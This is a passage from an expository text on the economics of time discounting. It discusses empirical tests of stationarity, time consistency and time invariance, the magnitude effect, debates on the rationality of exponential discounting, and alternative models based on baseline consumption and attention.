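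The questionnaire is much worse at distinguishing between theories of discounting. All 13,013 patterns fit D(t)u(x), and 95.7 per cent of them also fit exponential discounting. The smaller payment was always immediate, so no question delayed both payments, which would be the most direct test of stationarity.

Restricting the utility function makes the test more demanding. If the logarithm of u must be concave, 124 participants fit D(t)u(x) and 94 fit exponential discounting. If u must be a power function, the numbers fall to 70 and 39, and 67 participants fit a model that allows any form of decreasing impatience. These figures are still far better than chance, since only about 29 of the possible patterns fit exponential discounting with a power function. When Dziewulski ignored up to two of each person's answers, more than 150 participants fit every version. Many participants therefore failed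 because of only one or two answers, though ignoring two answers also makes the test easier to pass by chance.

### Tests with divided budgets

Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, give a similar test for people who divide money between dates, as in a convex time budget. They assume that u is concave but nothing else about its shape.

Suppose a woman divides two budgets. The first covers today and five weeks from now, and each dollar she gives up today becomes $1.25. She takes $12 today and $5 later. The second covers dates five and ten weeks away, and each dollar she gives up at the earlier date becomes $1.11. She takes $4 at the earlier date and $15.56 at the later one. If she discounts exponentially, with a weekly factor δ, she cannot gain by moving a dollar within either budget, so

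u′(12) = 1.25 δ⁵ u′(5)
u′(4) = 1.11 δ⁵ u′(15.56).

Since u is concave, an extra dollar adds no more utility to $12 than to $4, and no more to $15.56 than to $5. Hence

1.25 δ⁵ u′(5) = u′(12) ≤ u′(4) = 1.11 δ⁵ u′(15.56) ≤ 1.11 δ⁵ u′(5),

which would make 1.25 no greater than 1.11. She is too keen on money today to fit any exponential discounter with concave utility. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting removes the contradiction with a β of 0.88, because β multiplies 1.25 and leaves 1.11 alone.

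The general condition of Echenique and colleagues extends this argument to any number of budgets and dates. They applied it to the data of Andreoni and Sprenger, whose participants each divided 45 budgets, and to a 2016 experiment by Carvalho, Meier and Wang. Few participants in either experiment made choices that fitted exponential discounting. Allowing for quasi-hyperbolic discounting accounted for no additional participants in Andreoni and Sprenger's data and very few in the 2016 data. Even a sum with a separate concave utility function for each date fitted the choices of only about half the participants.

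Changing the discount function would not make the other half of the subjects fit. They may violate independence across periods, have utility that is not concave, or have made mistakes. The test does not distinguish between these explanations, and one careless choice among the 45 budgets can be enough to fail it. Careless choices affect the comparison between exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting less, because they should worsen the fit of both. The result of that comparison also agrees with Andreoni and Sprenger's own estimate of β, which was almost exactly 1.

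### The evidence on stationarity

Richard Thaler's 1981 questionnaire is one of the earliest and best-known pieces of evidence against exponential discounting. He asked students to imagine that they had won money in a lottery and to say how much they would need later to make waiting as attractive as taking the money now. Their median answers were:

| Amount now | In three months | In one year | In three years |
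|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $30 | $60 | $100 |
| $250 | $300 | $350 | $500 |
| $3,000 | $3,500 | $4,000 | $6,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, the one-year answers imply annual discount rates, with continuous compounding, of 139 per cent for $15, 34 per cent for $250 and 29 per cent for $3,000. Economists call this steeper discounting of small amounts the magnitude effect. As the construction of u showed, this pattern need not violate stationarity, because the difference can go into utility. With δ = 0.9, the one-year answers require only that u(15) = 0.9u(60), u(250) = 0.9u(350) and u(3,000) = 0.9u(4,000). This utility function satisfies all three:

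| Amount | $15 | $60 | $250 | $350 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 3 | 3.33 |

The utility function is also concave, so the magnitude effect does not require an unusual attitude to money. The effect does rule out utility proportional to money or to any power of it.

The discount rates also fall with delay. For $15 they are 277 per cent a year over three months, 139 per cent over one year and 63 per cent over three years. Some utility function fits these answers too, because the amounts in the three rows do not overlap and each row compares everything with a single payment now. Under stationarity, the step from $15 to $30 makes up for three months' wait, the step from $30 to $60 for nine months, and the step from $60 to $100 for two years. The extra money that makes up for a month's wait therefore falls from $5 to $3.33 and then to $1.67.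 Each extra dollar would have to raise utility by a larger percentage as the amount grows, so neither u nor its logarithm could be concave. That would be a strange utility function, and anyone who finds it implausible has a reason to doubt stationarity, but the answers do not refute it.

A direct test is to add the same delay to both payments. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, describes a 1994 experiment in which Green and co-authors did this with choices such as $20 now or $50 in three months. As the delay grew, participants switched from the smaller payment to the larger one.

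Arthur Attema, Han Bleichrodt, Kirsten Rohde and Peter Wakker made this kind of test quantitative in 2010 with time-tradeoff sequences. These repeat the equal steps used to construct D without stationarity, keeping the same two amounts throughout, so a person's impatience is decreasing if the gaps between dates get longer and increasing if they get shorter. Based on their results, the researchers rejected several popular discount functions and called for new ones that allow increasing impatience.

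Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. The average was a little below 1, which indicates a mild bias towards the present, but the estimates varied widely. Studies with money tended to find less bias than studies with other outcomes, such as effort. In studies with money, the estimates also depended on how soon participants received the payment for "today". Imai, Rutter and Camerer found signs that researchers had selectively reported results showing present bias, and correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other outcomes.

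The conclusion also depends on whether the researcher assumes the same D for all amounts. Ericson and Noor measured delay equivalents for a range of amounts. When they imposed a single D, they classified more than half of their participants as exponential discounters. But they rejected that assumption for 68 per cent of the sample, whose answers fitted amount-dependent discounting combined with a distorted sense of time.

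### Choosing again later

Everything so far concerns choices made on one day. To find out whether people change their minds, an experimenter has to ask them again. Consider three choices:

| Day of choice | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 today | $110 in a week |
| Today | $100 in four weeks | $110 in five weeks |
| In four weeks | $100 that day | $110 a week later |

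Stationarity requires the same answer in the top and middle rows, time consistency in the middle and bottom rows, and time invariance in the top and bottom rows. If any two of these conditions hold, all three answers agree, so the remaining condition holds. Halevy (2015) proved this for preferences in general in *Time Consistency*.

It follows that nobody can violate just one of the conditions. Someone who violates stationarity must also violate time consistency or time invariance, and a test on a single day cannot show which.

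Halevy ran experiments that could distinguish time consistency from stationarity. In the main one, participants answered lists of choices such as $100 now against a smaller or larger payment in a week. At least half of the participants were time consistent, but only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent participants also had stationary preferences.

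The table applies these proportions to 100 people, assuming exactly half are time consistent. Its five rows are the only possible combinations, and the explanations draw on *Weighted Temporal Utility* (Gerber and Rohde, 2013).

| Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent | A possible cause | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Exponential discounting with fixed tastes | about 38 |
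| No | No | Yes | The value of money changes over time, as she expected | about 12 |
| Yes | No | No | Exponential discounting, but tastes differ on each day of choice | about 25 |
| No | Yes | No | The same non-exponential D on every day of choice | about 25, with the row below |
| No | No | No | Non-exponential D and changing tastes | |

A researcher who tested only stationarity would expect about 37 of the 100 people to change their minds. About 12 of those 37 would keep to their original choices, and about 25 of the people who passed the test would change their minds. At most a quarter of the 100 fit the usual explanation, in which a fixed bias towards the present makes people abandon their plans.

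A 2017 study by Janssens, Kramer and Swart in rural Nigeria had similar results. Callender reports in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that 43.4 per cent of participants violated time consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. More people violated time invariance than either of the other conditions. People who changed their minds despite having stationary preferences tended to be short of cash after unexpected falls in income.

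### Whether violating stationarity is irrational

Economists came to regard exponential discounting as a standard of rationality largely because of a 1955 result by Robert Strotz. He showed that exponential discounting guarantees that someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on following it, and that other discount functions do not. People who abandon their plans can lose money. Suppose someone owns a claim to $100 in a year, but today would prefer $120 in a year and a week. A dealer charges her $1 to exchange the claim. When the year is up, she prefers $100 at once, and the dealer charges her another $1 to change it back, so she has paid $2 to end up with the claim she started with.

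Callender objects that this argument supports time consistency. Someone who prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, and $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, holds both preferences today and has not changed her mind. If she still wants the $120 when the year is up, the dealer earns only one fee, and she gets the payment she wanted. The 12 people in the second row of the table are in this position.

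The argument also needs time invariance to reach stationarity. Callender thinks the best case for time invariance is that a date is not in itself a reason to value something more or less. Combined with the danger of losing money to a dealer, this implies exponential discounting. He rejects both parts of the argument.

To profit from a person's change of mind, the dealer must know that it will happen, when, and at what price, and few people ever meet such a dealer. The departure from exponential discounting may also be too small to matter. Someone with weights 1, 0.5, 0.24 instead of 1, 0.5, 0.25 may never receive an offer for which the difference changes her choice. Keeping to a plan is not always sensible either, since people learn things and their tastes change. It would be odd, not rational, to buy an orange car only because you wanted one ten years ago. Dates matter too, because people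 age and die. Callender once owned a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank, and he thinks that expecting to be dead is an excellent reason to discount. Philosophers usually reply that these reasons concern death or uncertainty, not time itself, but he doubts that anyone can separate the two.

*Time consistency and stationarity*, a philosophical essay, reaches a similar verdict, that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

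*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* defends stationarity by distinguishing two ways in which time might be irrelevant to value. If it does not matter whether an event is past, present or future, a person's ranking should not change as the present moves along the calendar (time consistency). If the calendar date does not matter, shifting the payments and the day of choice together should not change the ranking (time invariance). Someone who accepts both conditions must accept stationarity.

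Wanting champagne on one's birthday but not the day after is an obvious counterexample to stationarity. The defence treats birthday champagne as a different outcome from ordinary champagne, so that the date enters u and D stays exponential. But this makes stationarity hard to test. If the same bottle counts as a different outcome on a different date, an experimenter can never delay two options without changing them, and no choice could violate the axiom. Callender makes a similar complaint about theories that apply exponential discounting only to a person's ultimate preferences.

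The defence also does not limit the size of the discount rate. It allows someone to care how long she must wait between two payments, and so to discount at 50 per cent a year. A stricter neutrality, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one does so whatever the delivery dates, would rule out discounting altogether. Anyone convinced by the argument about dates has to explain why it does not lead to this conclusion, which Ramsey accepted.

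The case against non-stationary preferences is strongest for people who also plan to apply the same preferences each day, measuring delays from that day. A study that asks its questions only once cannot identify these people.

### Income that changes over time

Some people may value money differently at different dates because their circumstances will differ. Gerber and Rohde, who build on a 2009 argument by Jawwad Noor, suppose that a person adds each payment to what she would have consumed anyway. If her baseline consumption at date t is b_t, a payment of x is worth

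D(t)[u(b_t + x) − u(b_t)].

Suppose a student consumes $100 this year and expects to consume $400 in every later year. She has square-root utility and an annual discount factor of 0.9. A payment of $100 now adds √200 − √100 = 4.14 to her utility. A payment of $120 next year adds √520 − √400 = 2.80, or 2.52 after discounting, so she takes the $100. If both payments come five years later, her baseline is $400 at both dates. The $100 then adds 2.36 and the $120 still adds 2.52 after a year's discounting, so she chooses the $120.

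She violates stationarity although her discount function is exponential. When the five years have passed, she still chooses to wait, so she is time consistent. She violates time invariance because she takes $100 immediately this year but will not in five years. Gerber and Rohde regard such preferences as perfectly rational if she predicts her future consumption correctly.

An experimenter can test this account because the baseline must be the same for every payment on a given date. If the extra utility of $50 next year implies a baseline of $400, the extra utility of $200 next year must imply the same baseline. Gerber and Rohde turn this requirement into a condition on preferences, using lotteries to measure u.

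Changing baselines plausibly explain the choices of the Nigerian participants, whose incomes rose and fell, and of students who expect to earn more. They are a less convincing explanation when people treat today differently from next week, unless payday falls in between. Gerber and Rohde also show that their wider theory, in which probability and delay together determine the weight on a payment, can reproduce eight typical choices from earlier experiments if the baseline rises from 100 to 105. In one pair of those choices, people take 100 guilders now over 110 in four weeks, but wait for the 110 when both payments are 26 weeks further away. The weights alone would produce this reversal even if the baseline stayed at 100, so the reversal is not evidence that baselines change.

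### Attention to other payments

The baseline account keeps the discounted sum. Wang (2026), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, gives it up and assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention to divide among the periods of a stream. A period gets more attention if its payment is larger, and less if there are more periods to consider. The weight on the payment s_t is

w_t = d_t e^(u(s_t)/λ) / Σ_i d_i e^(u(s_i)/λ),

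where d_t is the weight before she looks at the payments and λ measures how costly it is to shift attention. The weights always add up to 1.

The model can explain why an extra payment sometimes makes an option less attractive. In an experiment Wang describes, Scholten and Read (2014) added £3 in a year to an offer of £75 today, and people became more likely to choose £100 in a year instead. Suppose the utilities are 2 for £75, 2.22 for £100 and 0.1 for £3, with yearly periods, λ = 1 and d_t = 1. On its own, £75 today gets all the attention and is worth 2. The £100 shares attention with an empty first year, which reduces its value to 2.00, so the person is indifferent. Adding £3 to the £75 draws 13 per cent of the attention to next year, and the combination is worth only 1.75.

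An explicit zero has nearly the same effect. With the same numbers, "£75 today and £0 in a year" is worth 1.76, although it describes the same payments as "£75 today". Experimenters have found that people become more patient when the sooner option is written this way, and that adding "£0 today" to the later option makes no difference. Wang's explanation is that someone considering a payment in a year already has the earlier periods in mind.

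These findings conflict with other assumptions besides stationarity. Someone who prefers £75 to £75 plus £3 violates the assumption that more money in any period is better. Someone whose choice depends on whether a zero is stated is not treating a dated outcome as a stream with zeros in all other periods.

For a single payment with d_t = 1, the formula becomes w_t = 1/(1 + te^(−u/λ)). This is a hyperbola whose steepness depends on the amount, so the model also produces decreasing impatience and steeper discounting of small amounts. If d_t falls exponentially, adding the same delay to both options can make a person less patient when the gap between the payments is long and the difference in utility is small. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) reported reversals in this direction.

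The model covers a lot with one extra parameter, but the £3 experiment gives it only limited support. One of the axioms from which Wang derives the weights already states that adding a payment to the end of a stream gives a value between those of the old stream and the new payment. The experiment is therefore evidence for that axiom, not separate evidence for the formula. The explanation of why "£0 today" has no effect also relies on an assumption about which periods people have in mind, and choices alone do not reveal those periods.

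### Axioms that hold approximately

A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish someone who misses by a dollar from someone who chooses at random. Dziewulski therefore also measures how far each person is from passing. He reduces every rejected amount by the same percentage and finds the smallest reduction that makes the choices fit. For the woman who takes $100 now over $110 in a week, and $110 in 12 weeks over $100 in 10 weeks, this reduction is about 3 per cent if u is a power function. If u can be any increasing function, even a tiny reduction is enough, because utility can then jump between $109.99 and $110. So the measure is informative only if u is restricted in some way.

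*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* starts from the axiom and examines what follows when preferences violate it slightly. As explained in the discussion of nearly stationary preferences, if utility is proportional to money and the violations are no more than about 5 per cent, D stays within about 5 per cent of some exponential function.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.96 is a useful check on the bound, since 0.96 is close to the typical estimate of β for money. It violates stationarity by about 4 per cent for every pair of positive delays, and D(t) is 4 per cent below δ^t at every date after today. No other exponential function fits better, because one with a factor other than δ ends up further from D at long delays. The bound is therefore almost exact here.

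Preferences can reverse even when the two payments are close in value. Suppose δ is 0.9 a year, so that a day's delay removes only about 0.03 per cent of a payment's value. Someone with β = 0.96 takes $100 now over $103 tomorrow, which is worth $98.85 to her, but prefers $103 in 11 days to $100 in 10. An experimenter who uses margins this narrow will easily reject stationarity. But an economist who uses δ^t for the same person will overvalue her future payments by only 4 per cent, and will predict her choices correctly whenever neither payment is immediate. The violation matters only when the decisions of interest are close and involve immediate money.

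The paper also considers a relaxation that requires violations to shrink with the combined delay at least as fast as the discount weight. If D falls steadily towards zero, this relaxed condition still permits only exactly exponential discounting. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting fails, for example, because with β = 0.96 the violation stays at 4 per cent however long the delay, while the discount weight falls towards zero.

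A last result drops the assumption that utility is proportional to money, and measures violations in time instead. Under exact stationarity, x after t years is as good as $100 after γ(x) + t years, where γ(x) is the delay equivalent of x. Suppose the delay that makes a person indifferent differs from γ(x) + t by up to six months, and that an extra year's delay never lowers a present equivalent by more than about 10 per cent. Six months can then change a present equivalent by at most about 5 per cent, so the stationary formula predicts her present equivalents to within that margin, whatever the shape of her utility function.
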